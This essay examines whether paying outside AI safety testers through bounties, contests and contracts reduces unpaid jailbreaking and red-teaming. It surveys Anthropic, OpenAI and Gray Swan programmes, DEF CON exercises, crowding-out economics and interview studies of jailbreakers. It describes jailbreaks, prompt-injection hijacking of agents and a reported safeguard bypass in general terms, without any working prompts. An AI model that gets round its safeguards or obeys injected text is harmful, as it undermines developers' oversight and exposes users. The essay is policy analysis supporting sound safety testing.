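# Would Paying Outside Safety Testers Crowd Out Volunteer Safety Research?

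## Who tests AI models, with and without pay

AI companies learn about faults in their models partly from people they do not employ. Some are hobbyists who post their findings on social media, and others are academics who publish them in papers. Both are volunteer testers because neither the model's developer nor a contractor pays them for the work, though a university may pay their salary. Since 2023 the companies have also paid for testing through contracts, prize contests and rewards for each flaw found. Economists and psychologists have long argued over whether paying for something people already do for free can reduce how much of it gets done. If so, an AI company that starts paying testers could lose some of its volunteers.

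A company gains from paying testers only if the total number of useful flaws found rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that volunteers find 40 a year and that paid testers would find 30. The total rises only if volunteers still find more than 10 a year once the payments start. The public has a separate stake, because volunteers tend to publish what they find, while many paid testers sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs).

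A single outside finding can have large consequences. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. By the company's own assessment, the bypass was minor and many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers were professionals, but the episode shows why a developer would want to hear about such findings first.

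### Terms

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to understand or fix the failure. Much red teaming of AI models involves looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour that is barely harmful. The companies pay most for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden topics. Anthropic explained in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that, for the bounty it announced in August 2024, a jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

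A bounty is a payment only for a valid finding, under rules published in advance. Someone who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing, unlike a tester paid by contract or by the hour. Companies often hire a specialist firm such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to run the scheme.

A disclosure programme lets outsiders report flaws, with or without payment. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, covers the company's internet-facing systems. Anthropic asks anyone whose finding affects several AI companies to report it to each of them. Such policies often include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.

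### Volunteer testers

Unpaid testing began in public almost as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users posted jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit, and others copied and varied them. Many people still look for such flaws and share them on Twitter for their own entertainment, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Within days of Fable 5's release, a security researcher publicly claimed to have broken its safety controls. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers.

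University groups took up the subject at about the same time. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) cite five studies from 2023 alone, including work from Brown University and Carnegie Mellon, as part of "a rich body of AI flaws". They add that a lack of reporting channels and legal protection for researchers had held back further work.

Nobody keeps a register of volunteer testers, so any figure for their number is a guess, but public events give some idea of the interest. In August 2023, about 2,200 people tried to make chatbots from eight companies misbehave at DEF CON, the yearly hacking convention in Las Vegas. A second exercise followed there in August 2024, this time with money on offer. Participants tested OLMo, an openly published language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 people took part and prepared 200 reports, and the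 organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 pot.

The 2024 exercise is the better documented of the two, because McGregor and colleagues helped to run it and recorded what went wrong. Participants had to show a "flaw", which meant unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. A panel judged each report on its importance, its evidence and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The panel compared the task to a small peer review, repeated 200 times. It sent most reports back at the first stage, typically because they contained only one prompt that had produced one bad answer. The panel wanted evidence of systematic failure, and a single bad answer may be chance because a language model's output varies.

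During the first day, the judges added a $50 payment for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 payment for systematic failures. The smaller payment kept people going, but it also brought in many jailbreaks that participants could mass-produce at $50 each, and by the evening the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. Within hours, the prices were affecting what people submitted. The exercise had no unpaid comparison group, so it can't show whether the same people would have come without the money.

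### Paid testing programmes, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. That September it set up the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of specialists it pays for project work, often under non-disclosure agreements.

Bounties for model behaviour took longer to appear. By August 2024 Anthropic was already rewarding invited researchers for finding safety problems in its released models, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) slightly overstated the case when it reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot output. Anthropic's new scheme, also by invitation, gave testers access to safeguards it had not yet deployed and offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Outsiders could apply if they had experience in AI security or could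 show skill at finding jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, 183 people actively took part over two months, each trying to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions.

Open contests started a month later, in September 2024, when Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, launched its Arena, a website where people compete for prize money by getting models to break their rules. Anthropic ran its own public challenge, with eight levels, from 3 to 10 February 2025. It drew 339 participants, and four teams shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

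Anthropic then went back to inviting testers. Its May 2025 bounty offered up to $25,000, only for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bounty closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants into a successor programme (Anthropic, 2025). At the same time, it began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media, but did not promise to pay for them.

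In July 2025 Anthropic was still the only one of seven developers compared by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, to pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. Google's scheme excluded jailbreaks, Meta's covered only privacy and security, and OpenAI had offered safety researchers early access to models without announcing any payment. That same month, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear ten questions on biological and chemical safety, and $10,000 to the first team to clear them with several prompts. Applicants needed relevant experience, and a non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated these terms for the company's next model.

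In 2026 OpenAI was running two bounty programmes at once. On 25 March it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, mainly for faults in agents, which are AI systems that browse the web or take other actions for a user. A typical case is prompt injection, in which text planted by a third party hijacks the agent. The programme requires the hijack to work at least half the time and leaves jailbreaks to private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026). The other programme, a biology bounty, had been a series of campaigns tied to particular models. OpenAI announced that on 9 July it made this bounty a continuing private programme and doubled the main reward.

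Anthropic added a HackerOne channel that summer and invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 that unlock help with cyberattacks, but it announced no reward. Gray Swan relaunched its Arena in October with its largest contest so far, on prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

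The main terms in the second half of 2026 were these:

| Programme | Who may enter | Reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | Invited testers, and applicants with relevant experience | Up to $35,000 | NDA |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, less for partial success | NDA |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public, through an application page | Up to $7,500 | No NDA announced |
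| Anthropic channel for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks | Security researchers | None announced | No NDA announced |
| Gray Swan Arena contest, October 2026 | Public | Share of $300,000 | NDA only in separate private contests |

The figure for Anthropic's bounty comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, and the maximum for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty comes from the journalist Tom Quinn.

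Most of the 2024 DEF CON participants tried jailbreaks when they could choose their own approach. The large rewards for jailbreaks require an application and an NDA, and OpenAI's public bounty does not cover them. A beginner who jailbreaks a chatbot in their spare time and posts the result is therefore usually doing work that no developer has offered to pay them for. This narrows the range of volunteer work that a bounty could directly discourage, although volunteers might still resent seeing others paid.

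### Safety bounties and security bounties

News reports often confuse two kinds of bounty. A security bounty pays for reports of faults in a company's software and infrastructure, such as a bug that lets a stranger read a customer's data. Many kinds of firms have offered these for years. A safety bounty pays for reports of bad behaviour by the model itself. Under the rules of Anthropic's security bounty, as of 7 May 2026, jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are "out of scope", and anyone who finds one should email a separate address. In the same rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish security vulnerabilities but asks them to wait for its written confirmation.

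Software vulnerabilities differ from model safety failures in that they are usually either present or absent, and an engineer can patch them. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, and describes software vulnerabilities as easier to find and patch. A model can also do harm with no attacker present. McGregor and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed court briefs containing case law that a chatbot had made up. It is hard to say whether such an error is a defect that deserves a report or part of a known failure rate. The two categories overlap for agents, where a prompt injection can be both a safety failure and a way to steal data, and OpenAI's staff pass reports between the company's two programmes.

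Security bounties pay far more. OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 with a maximum of $20,000 and raised that to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025). It raised rewards again in November 2026, when the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). A critical fault in a core product now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. The maximum for exceptional findings stayed at $100,000, but bonuses for good reports and loyalty can raise the total to $172,000. The same week, OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would join its own teams in attacking its defences. The security bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks, so the $172,000 figure is a poor guide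 to what a volunteer tester of models could earn.

On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed its unpaid vulnerability disclosure programme to new reports and directed reporters to its paid bounty programme instead.

### People who do both

Volunteers and paid testers are largely the same people at different times. The best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer whose only qualification, according to Kahn, was a knack for tricking models. Gray Swan now offers beginners' exercises and training certificates, and it invites the strongest contestants to work on real testing engagements. About 15,000 people have joined the Arena's channel on the chat service Discord. They are hard to classify as volunteers or paid testers because a contest with a fixed pot pays only some entrants, and the rest have in effect tested for free.

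Over a weekend at DEF CON, one security engineer went from submitting single jailbreaks to producing systematic demonstrations. He was new to the kind of evidence the judges wanted, and their refusals frustrated him. He collected some payments of $50 and was frustrated again when those stopped. After several talks with the judges, he produced the demonstrations, which won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus and brought his total to $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early payments. This is the judges' impression of one man, but it runs against the idea that small sums put people off.

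The entry rules also lead people to move between the groups. OpenAI asked applicants to its 2025 biology bounties for a brief track record, and Anthropic asks for proven skill at finding jailbreaks. A hobbyist with no job in the field can show such skill most easily by pointing to flaws found without pay. Some people may therefore do unpaid testing to qualify for paid work, and they would lose that reason if a company stopped paying.

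## What crowding out means and how the argument for it runs

Economists first used the phrase "crowding out" for government spending that reduces private investment, according to *Markets and the crowding out of conservation‐relevant behavior*. Government borrowing can push up interest rates, and firms then invest less because loans cost more. Researchers later applied the phrase to motives. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, insist that this differs from the older sense, in which people respond to changed prices but still want the same things. In their sense, a payment changes what a person wants to do.

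An AI company that starts paying testers could lose volunteer work in either of these ways, and in at least three others. These losses need different remedies. A company can loosen a non-disclosure agreement, for example, but that won't bring back a hobbyist who has stopped enjoying the work.

### Five kinds of loss

Motivational crowding out occurs when an offer of payment makes a person less willing to do something for free. Suppose a teacher spends Sunday evenings jailbreaking chatbots for fun and posts the results. A developer then offers $50 for each jailbreak, and the teacher starts to see the work as a badly paid job. When the offer ends, he stops jailbreaking chatbots, even though he has as much free time as before.

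To detect this, a researcher would need the teacher's hours before, during and after the offer, and the same figures for similar testers who received no offer. Promberger and Marteau (2013) explain in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* that psychologists and economists look at different parts of such a record. Psychologists usually take the reward away and then compare how long people continue by choice with how long a never-rewarded group does. Economists usually check whether people do less of the rewarded activity while the payment is still on offer. The two tests can give different results for the same bounty. If the teacher works more while the $50 is on offer and less afterwards, an economist who stops measuring when the offer ends will conclude that the bounty worked.

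Displacement occurs when people shift effort from unpaid to paid work without any change in their motives. Suppose a student spends ten hours a week testing an openly published model. A company offers her a contract to spend those hours testing its own model instead, and she accepts. She likes testing as much as before, but she no longer tests the open model. The company records ten new hours of testing a week, although the total has not changed. Detecting this would require tracking the same people across every model and programme they work on. In *Will There Be Blood?*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012) found similar displacement in blood donation. Much of the extra turnout at drives with rewards came from donors who had left neighbouring drives that offered none.

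Spillover is the effect that paying some people has on others who receive nothing. Suppose two friends test models together and one of them wins $5,000 in a contest. The other may decide it is foolish to keep posting jailbreaks for free, or she may take the prize as a sign that the work matters and do more of it. Studies of other volunteers have found effects in both directions. In an experiment with the American Red Cross, *Rewarding Volunteers* found that when the organisation told some people about gift cards for giving blood, others it had not officially told also became more likely to donate, perhaps because they hoped for a card themselves. In open-source software, the *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) links growing company involvement to fewer new volunteers, but it also cites evidence that companies acting as collaborators can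 attract more.

Measuring spillover requires data from people who never took payment. A researcher would compare those who worked alongside paid testers, or at least heard about the payments, with those who did neither.

Withheld findings are results that a tester would have published but keeps private because of the terms of payment. Suppose a chemist under contract finds a universal jailbreak and reports it. The developer fixes it, but three other developers with the same weakness never hear of it. The chemist's motives and working hours have not changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) has such terms, as did the company's 2025 biology bounties. The contracts alone can't show how much the public loses, because some of these flaws would not have been found without payment. A better measure would compare the number of valid reports a company receives with the number that later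 become public, and what the same testers published before and after they signed.

Review overload happens when reports are so numerous or weak that checking them uses up reviewers' time. Suppose a developer offers $100 for each valid report and receives 3,000 reports in a month. A volunteer who submitted a careful study waits ten weeks for an answer and sends no more. Evidence of overload would be in the developer's own records of how many reports arrived, how many were valid, how long each waited, and whether unpaid reporters came back.

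Software companies already have this problem. Google paused one of its bounties in October 2026 because its reviewers could not keep up with automated reports, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). But payment can't be the only cause. The open-source project curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026, and *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how reports then returned in large numbers and were of better quality. By October the false reports had almost gone, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), and the number of good ones had become the burden.

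Some fields have records that could separate these effects. *The effects of monetary compensation on paid volunteers* uses German income tax returns from before and after 2013, when the government raised the amount that volunteers could receive tax-free. The study found no evidence of a change in how long affected volunteers stayed in their positions, and no effect on their donations or their earnings from other work. These volunteers were already receiving money, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when volunteers are first paid. A researcher could assemble part of a similar record for AI testing from public posts, papers and contest results, but it would leave out the hours that people spend without finding anything.

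### When a volunteer takes a testing job

Suppose the student stops posting about the open model in the week she signs her contract. She could have stopped even if the money didn't reduce her interest. She has ten fewer free hours a week, and a bakery job with the same hours would have cut her unpaid testing too. Her contract may forbid her to post. She may even have taken the job because she likes testing so much that she wants to do it all day.

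A study of Rust, an open-source programming language to which both volunteers and company employees contribute, gives some support to that last possibility. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (Zhang 2024) found that core paid developers contributed more often than volunteers, and that paid developers were more likely to become long-term contributors. Companies may simply hire the people who are already most committed, in which case taking a paid job is a sign of strong interest.

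The student's unpaid hours after the contract ends are more informative than her unpaid hours when it begins. If she goes back to ten a week, the contract only displaced her effort. If she goes back to four, while similar testers who never had a contract still do ten, her motivation has probably weakened. Even then, she may have tested for free mainly to qualify for paid work. In that case, she has lost a career reason to volunteer, and her intrinsic motivation was never large.

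A full recovery would not quite prove that the payment did no harm either, because the student could have cared less about the work during her contract and recovered when it ended. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, distinguish incentives that change people's behaviour only while they are in place from incentives that change what people value for years afterwards.

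Bowles and Polanía-Reyes open with a story that shows how hard such cases are to interpret. The economist Thomas Schelling worked in the White House in the early 1950s, when staff willingly came in on Saturdays to finish Friday's meetings. The president then ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, and the Saturday meetings almost stopped. The pay may have crowded out the staff's motivation, but it also made Saturday meetings expensive, which gave whoever called them a reason to call fewer.

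### The argument in five premises

The case against paying testers usually starts from motivational crowding out, but it needs a good deal more. In full it runs as follows:

1. People do much of the valuable outside testing from intrinsic motives.
2. Payment weakens those motives.
3. The work lost in this way exceeds the price effect, which is the extra work that comes simply because testing now pays.
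4. The loss reaches people who receive no payment.
5. Paid work does not replace what is lost.

If all five hold, paying outside testers leaves less valuable testing than there was before.

It is easy to slide from the claim that payment weakens motives to the claim that it reduces work. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes keep them apart with a simple model, in which the value to a person of doing one more unit of work is

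θ = φ + s + λ₀(1 + λc + λm·s)

Here φ is the person's own share of the work's benefit, s is the payment, and λ₀ is the strength of the person's other motives when nobody pays. Being paid at all changes those motives by the proportion λc, and each extra dollar changes them by a further λm. When both are zero, a dollar of payment adds a dollar to θ. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call it crowding out when a dollar of payment adds less than a dollar to θ, and "strong crowding out" when the payment makes θ fall. Premise 3 needs strong crowding out, while any crowding out is enough for premise 2.

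An invented example shows that payment can weaken a volunteer's motive and still increase the work she does. Suppose her enjoyment and sense of duty are worth $20 an hour to her, any payment halves that value, and φ and λm are zero. If she is paid $5 an hour, she gets $5 plus $10, or $15, so she does less work than she did unpaid. If she is paid $30, she gets $40 and does more. The break-even payment is $10. Her motive weakens by the same amount in each case, so whether the company gains or loses work depends only on the size of the payment.

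An experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reanalysed, had a similar result. In it, 192 German students could contribute to a common project. Pure self-interest would have led them to give 25 units each, but without a bonus they gave 37 on average. A small bonus for the highest contributor made no significant difference. With a large bonus they gave 53, when self-interest alone would have led them to give 50. The amount they gave beyond self-interest fell from about 12 units to 3, while their total giving rose by 16. The large bonus weakened the students' other motives without reducing what they gave, so premise 2 held and premise 3 failed.

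People who aren't paid have no price effect to offset a weaker motive. If just hearing about the payments also halves another volunteer's enjoyment, from $20 to $10, she gets no payment to make up the difference. This makes premise 4 important for AI testing, where the best-paid programmes accept only selected applicants. The few who get in will usually test more than before, because they have contracted to do so or hope for a large reward. Total testing will fall only if the many people outside the programmes cut back by more than this increase. The argument needs premise 4 unless a programme offers payment to nearly everyone who tests.

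Premise 5 is about the value of the work rather than the amount, which premise 3 covers. Paid testers could find more serious flaws in fewer hours, because some of them get access to safeguards that the public can't yet try. Their work could also be less valuable if the contract limits them to one topic or keeps their results private.

Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. The claim that a payment will bring in less extra work than its price effect would suggest needs only the first two. The claim that volunteers will do fewer unpaid hours needs none of the five, since displacement is enough. The claim that the public will learn less about AI models does not need premises 2, 3 or 4. If paid programmes hire people who used to publish, and too little of their new work becomes public to replace the old, published work falls even if everyone is as keen as before. This conclusion is much easier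 to defend than the full one, and it depends more on contracts than on psychology.

### A worked example

These figures are invented. Suppose 200 volunteers give 1,000 hours a month to testing and publish everything they do. The 20 most active give 200 of those hours, and the other 180 give 800. A company then hires the 20 for 1,200 hours a month in all, which leaves them no time for unpaid testing. Their contracts let them publish a fifth of the paid work, or 240 hours' worth.

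| Hours a month | Before hiring | The other 180 carry on as before | They cut their hours by 5% | They stop entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Unpaid work | 1,000 | 800 | 760 | 0 |
| Total work | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,960 | 1,200 |
| Published work | 1,000 | 1,040 | 1,000 | 240 |

Total work rises even if all 180 other volunteers stop, because the 1,200 paid hours exceed the original 1,000. The argument therefore fails on this measure, however badly the payments affect other people's motives.

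A small cut in volunteering would be enough to reduce the total amount of published work. The 240 published paid hours replace the 200 that the hired testers used to publish, a gain of 40. Those 40 hours are 5% of the 800 that the other 180 volunteers give, so if they cut back by more than 5%, published work drops below its old level. A 5% cut is about 13 minutes a month for each of them, or nine average volunteers quitting. A change that small would be hard to notice without good records, and it could happen for reasons unrelated to money.

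The result depends heavily on the share of paid work that becomes public. If half does, the other 180 could cut their hours by 50% before published work fell below 1,000 hours. If one sixth does, the paid testers publish the same 200 hours as before, so any cut by the others reduces the total. Below one sixth, published work falls even if the others change nothing.

Cost gives the company another reason to care about the volunteers. It spends $60,000 a month on paid testing at $50 an hour. If the other 180 volunteers carry on, total testing rises by 1,000 hours a month, so each extra hour costs $60. If they all stop, the total rises by only 200 hours and each extra hour costs $300, five times as much.

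Hours are also only a rough measure of findings. Twenty people may think of fewer kinds of attack than 200 would, however long they work, and an experienced tester may find in an hour what a beginner would miss in a month. But total and published work would still differ if we counted findings instead of hours. A company that wants its own model tested would look at the total, and could call the programme a success even if all the unpaid volunteers had stopped. In that case, a university group that relies on published findings would have lost 760 of its 1,000 hours. Whether payment has crowded out volunteer research in this example therefore depends on whether one cares about total or published work.

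## Why people look for model flaws without pay

The case against paying testers starts from the premise that people do much of the valuable outside testing from intrinsic motives. The most detailed evidence comes from the weeks after ChatGPT's release, when hardly anyone could earn money by jailbreaking a chatbot. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were jailbreaking chatbots (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). Most did so mainly from intrinsic motives and in their own time.

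### The first jailbreakers

The interviewers approached the people who posted most about jailbreaks online, then asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, PhD students, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviewers also asked participants to share their screens, attack a model and explain what they were doing.

Inie and colleagues sort the intrinsic motives into curiosity, fun and concern about harm. One man described losing an hour or two to something he hadn't meant to try. Another participant wanted a fight scene between two fictional characters, got a story in which they discussed their feelings and hugged, and liked that better. A third, asked about purpose, said "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" One participant who was concerned about harm wanted the public to see that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,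 did not have AI under control, and that a clever opponent could break its safeguards at once.

The extrinsic motives were employment, the hope of being hired, and social recognition. Some participants worked on company red teams or as researchers in security and language processing. One thought he had to understand the new models quickly to keep working in his field. When the interviewers asked about other extrinsic rewards, many participants mentioned attention or credit from peers. One had ChatGPT rewrite a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result on Twitter.

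Inie and colleagues mostly don't give exact numbers, because they wanted to map the range of motives and think a count would reveal little about how strongly anyone felt. But they define "most" as more than 14 people, "many" as 7 to 13 and "some" as 4 to 6. So at least 15 of the 28 people looked for flaws for fun, 7 to 13 were also worried about harm, and 7 to 13 mentioned social credit. These counts only show who mentioned a motive, not which motive mattered most to a person who had several.

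The timing of the interviews limits what they can show about payment. Someone who would test models only for money had little reason to jailbreak ChatGPT in January 2023, so a study done then was almost certain to find other motives. The interviews show that fun, curiosity and concern were enough to get the activity started, but not how common those motives are among people who began after OpenAI, Anthropic and Gray Swan started paying.

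The choice of participants matters too. People who post a lot probably care more about an audience than people who report a flaw privately or tell nobody. The interviewers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed. Inie and colleagues suggest that tinkering with technology may appeal less to women, but leave the question to later research. One interviewee also joined the researchers and helped analyse the transcripts.

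Premise 1 is about valuable testing, and the study suggests that some of it came from amateurs. A member of a professional red team said that the team had started from an academic framework, then started over and done what Twitter users had been doing for months. Paid testers were therefore using methods that amateurs had supplied. One participant thought that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active. If he was right, a company could have quickly hired most of the leading amateurs, and the motives of those few people would have mattered more than the average hobbyist's.

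### Hobbyists since 2023

Jailbreaking soon spread well beyond that group. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). More than a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. The researchers had first screened 3,270 adults, and a little over a third of them used chatbots that often, so roughly one British adult in ten had tried some form of jailbreaking.

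Their reasons were evenly spread. Of these users, 121 people cited entertainment, 129 cited testing the chatbot's limits and 120 cited wanting the information, with some citing more than one. The questionnaire did not offer safety as an option. Two people added other reasons, neither about safety. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Few of these users are volunteer testers in any useful sense. A writer who gets the chatbot to produce a gory scene has no reason to write up how they did it, and would still want the scene if there were a bounty for jailbreaks.

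The more committed hobbyists have built communities. The largest well-documented one is BASI, a Discord server. The pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator launched it in May 2023 so that people could pool their methods, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024). Pliny and a fellow organiser, John V, said in Latent Space's podcast interview *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025) that it had about 40,000 members by December 2025. Many of them may only read posts, and John V gave no figure for active members. The server runs competitions with small giveaways, and its organisers accept partnerships only if the resulting data is open. John V also said that several AI security start-ups had copied material from the server to build their products.

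Pliny also leads BT6, a much smaller group that chooses its members for skill and integrity. It had 28 members, according to the notes Latent Space published with the episode. John V said that exchanging ideas and research with such people was "payment enough". Several of the members he named are established security professionals, and people who already earn a living in the field can more easily work without pay.

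BT6 does take paid contracts. The episode notes describe it as uninterested in any work whose data it can't publish, but John V was less strict in the interview. He told Latent Space that the group pushes for open data but will accept secrecy when that is the only way to try the newest systems, an approach he called being "open source up until we can't be". Access to an unreleased model can evidently tempt people who say they aren't tempted by money.

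Pliny, who stayed out of Anthropic's prize challenge over its closed data, described "liberating" models as central and linked it to freedom of speech and information. That motive doesn't fit neatly under fun or concern about harm. Pliny also regards safeguards built into a model as a waste of time and would rather fix the systems around it. A developer that pays for jailbreaks usually wants to strengthen those safeguards, so it would be asking Pliny to help with a project Pliny opposes, and a larger bounty would not change that. The interview is limited evidence because two organisers were describing their own groups to an audience that might join or hire them.

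Newer interviews with hobbyists are scarce because researchers have turned to people who test models as part of their job. For example, *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China, including company staff, contractors and five university researchers. The interviews covered how organisations run red teaming and what hinders it, and they provide little evidence about why anyone would do it without pay.

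### Academic researchers

Academics produce a large share of the testing that becomes public. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for published red-teaming datasets and code that found 107 meeting its criteria. Universities alone produced 39 of these, universities working with companies 34, companies alone 19, and open-source communities 15.

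They recruited 22 people from these projects for interviews, 15 of them PhD students. A common reason for starting was seeing ordinary users get past safeguards. One interviewee had seen Reddit users share detailed answers from ChatGPT about robbery. Another found an online forum where people discussed how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and that interviewee's team then collected the posts as data. If hobbyists stopped posting, some academics would lose a source of research ideas and data.

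Other interviewees saw a technical gap that suited their training. One postdoctoral researcher cared about new training methods and found rewriting prompts less worthwhile because it added little to the technology. Organisations influenced some choices. A PhD student was checking whether models met the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. The postdoctoral researcher had first entered a red-teaming competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, then expanded the work into bigger research projects. Several people cared most about what happens after a flaw is found, and wanted to find ways to fix many flaws at once.

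Alvarado Garcia and colleagues give no numbers for these motives, and their list is probably incomplete. It leaves out the need to publish, although PhD students generally need papers to finish their degrees and find jobs. People may prefer to give scientific reasons when they talk to fellow researchers about their work. The sample also came from published projects, so it missed anyone whose results had stayed private.

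Professional researchers who test models without pay from the developer count as volunteers for some purposes but not others. The developer gets their findings for free and would have to replace the researchers if they stopped, so any count of free testing should include them. But a university or a grant usually pays for their time, and their careers depend on the results. Because they already do this work as a job, a payment from the developer can hardly make it feel less like a hobby.

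The distinction applies better to projects than to people. Two of the PhD students had worked on red teaming during research internships. A student can test a company's model as a paid intern in July and the same model as an independent researcher in October. Only the October work is volunteer testing, even if the student was equally interested in both.

Academics respond to rewards other than money. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes an unpaid contest to find harmful pictures that image generators produce from text. The organisers could offer places on a public leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop, so they aimed their publicity at academics. 214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 of them submitted something.

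Premise 1 therefore holds better for hobbyists than for academics. The prominent jailbreakers of early 2023 did work that professionals found useful, and most did it mainly for its own sake. Much of the published research comes from people who may enjoy the work just as much but also have professional reasons to do it. Nobody has measured what share of the valuable findings comes from each group.

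### What payment might do to each motive

*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) discussed rewards for ordinary users who notice harmful behaviour in algorithms. It warned that badly designed rewards could make people less spontaneous or weaken their intrinsic motivation. The warning was not based on an experiment, and it does not specify which intrinsic motives are at risk. The interviews give good reason to consider these motives separately, because people who test for fun want something different from people who test to prevent harm.

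The table lists the expected effect of offering payment to each kind of tester, based on what that tester wants. Nobody has tested these predictions on people who look for flaws in AI models.

| Motive | What the tester wants | Likely effect of an offer of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fun and curiosity | To play with the model and see what happens | Less unpaid work if the offer makes play feel like a job |
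| Concern about harm | To get a flaw fixed or warn the public | More if the company seems to listen, less if others seem to have the problem in hand |
| Belief in openness | Public data and fewer restrictions on models | Little from the money, but refusal of secret work |
| Reputation | Credit from peers or a wider audience | More with public prizes, less with secrecy |
| Career hopes | A job or contract | More unpaid work before being hired, less afterwards |
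| Scientific interest | A new method or result | Little, unless the terms restrict publication |
| Wanting the answer | Something the model refuses to provide | None |

Fun seems the easiest motive for payment to damage, partly because people have to be paid for something definite. Anthropic's 2024 bounty set ten forbidden questions, whereas the early jailbreakers tried whatever amused them. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports a similar difficulty among 12 people whose companies paid users to check algorithms for harmful behaviour. Nine thought that letting users lead the work could attract people through interest and companionship, much as Wikipedia does, but one of the 12 could not see how to set a price for something so open-ended.

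Hobbyists can ignore a bounty. A reward for jailbreaks about biological weapons does not stop anyone from trying to get a model to write a scene in which two fictional characters hug. The reward would reduce this kind of testing only if hobbyists accepted it and then enjoyed the work less, or if they minded that other people were getting paid.

Concern about harm is harder to predict. Inie and colleagues call it intrinsic, but they define intrinsic motivation as interest and enjoyment, and someone worried about harm cares about a result. Suppose such a person reads that a developer has hired 50 specialists to test its next model, and she stops testing in her evenings. She is still as worried about harm but thinks her help is less necessary. Her posting record would look the same as that of someone who had lost their motivation. She might return if the specialists turned out to be doing a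 poor job, while the other person probably wouldn't.

The man who wanted to show that Altman did not have AI under control would react differently, because he wanted the public to see the failure and a paid, confidential report would hide it. He might take the money for one flaw and publish the next, or refuse the contract.

Secrecy also removes the reward for people who test to build a reputation. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak under a non-disclosure agreement may earn a lot of money, but can't turn the finding into a widely shared post. A public contest offers both money and credit. Some people also enjoy having an audience. One participant who used to perform improvised comedy told Inie and colleagues that posting a result and answering the replies were part of the same play.

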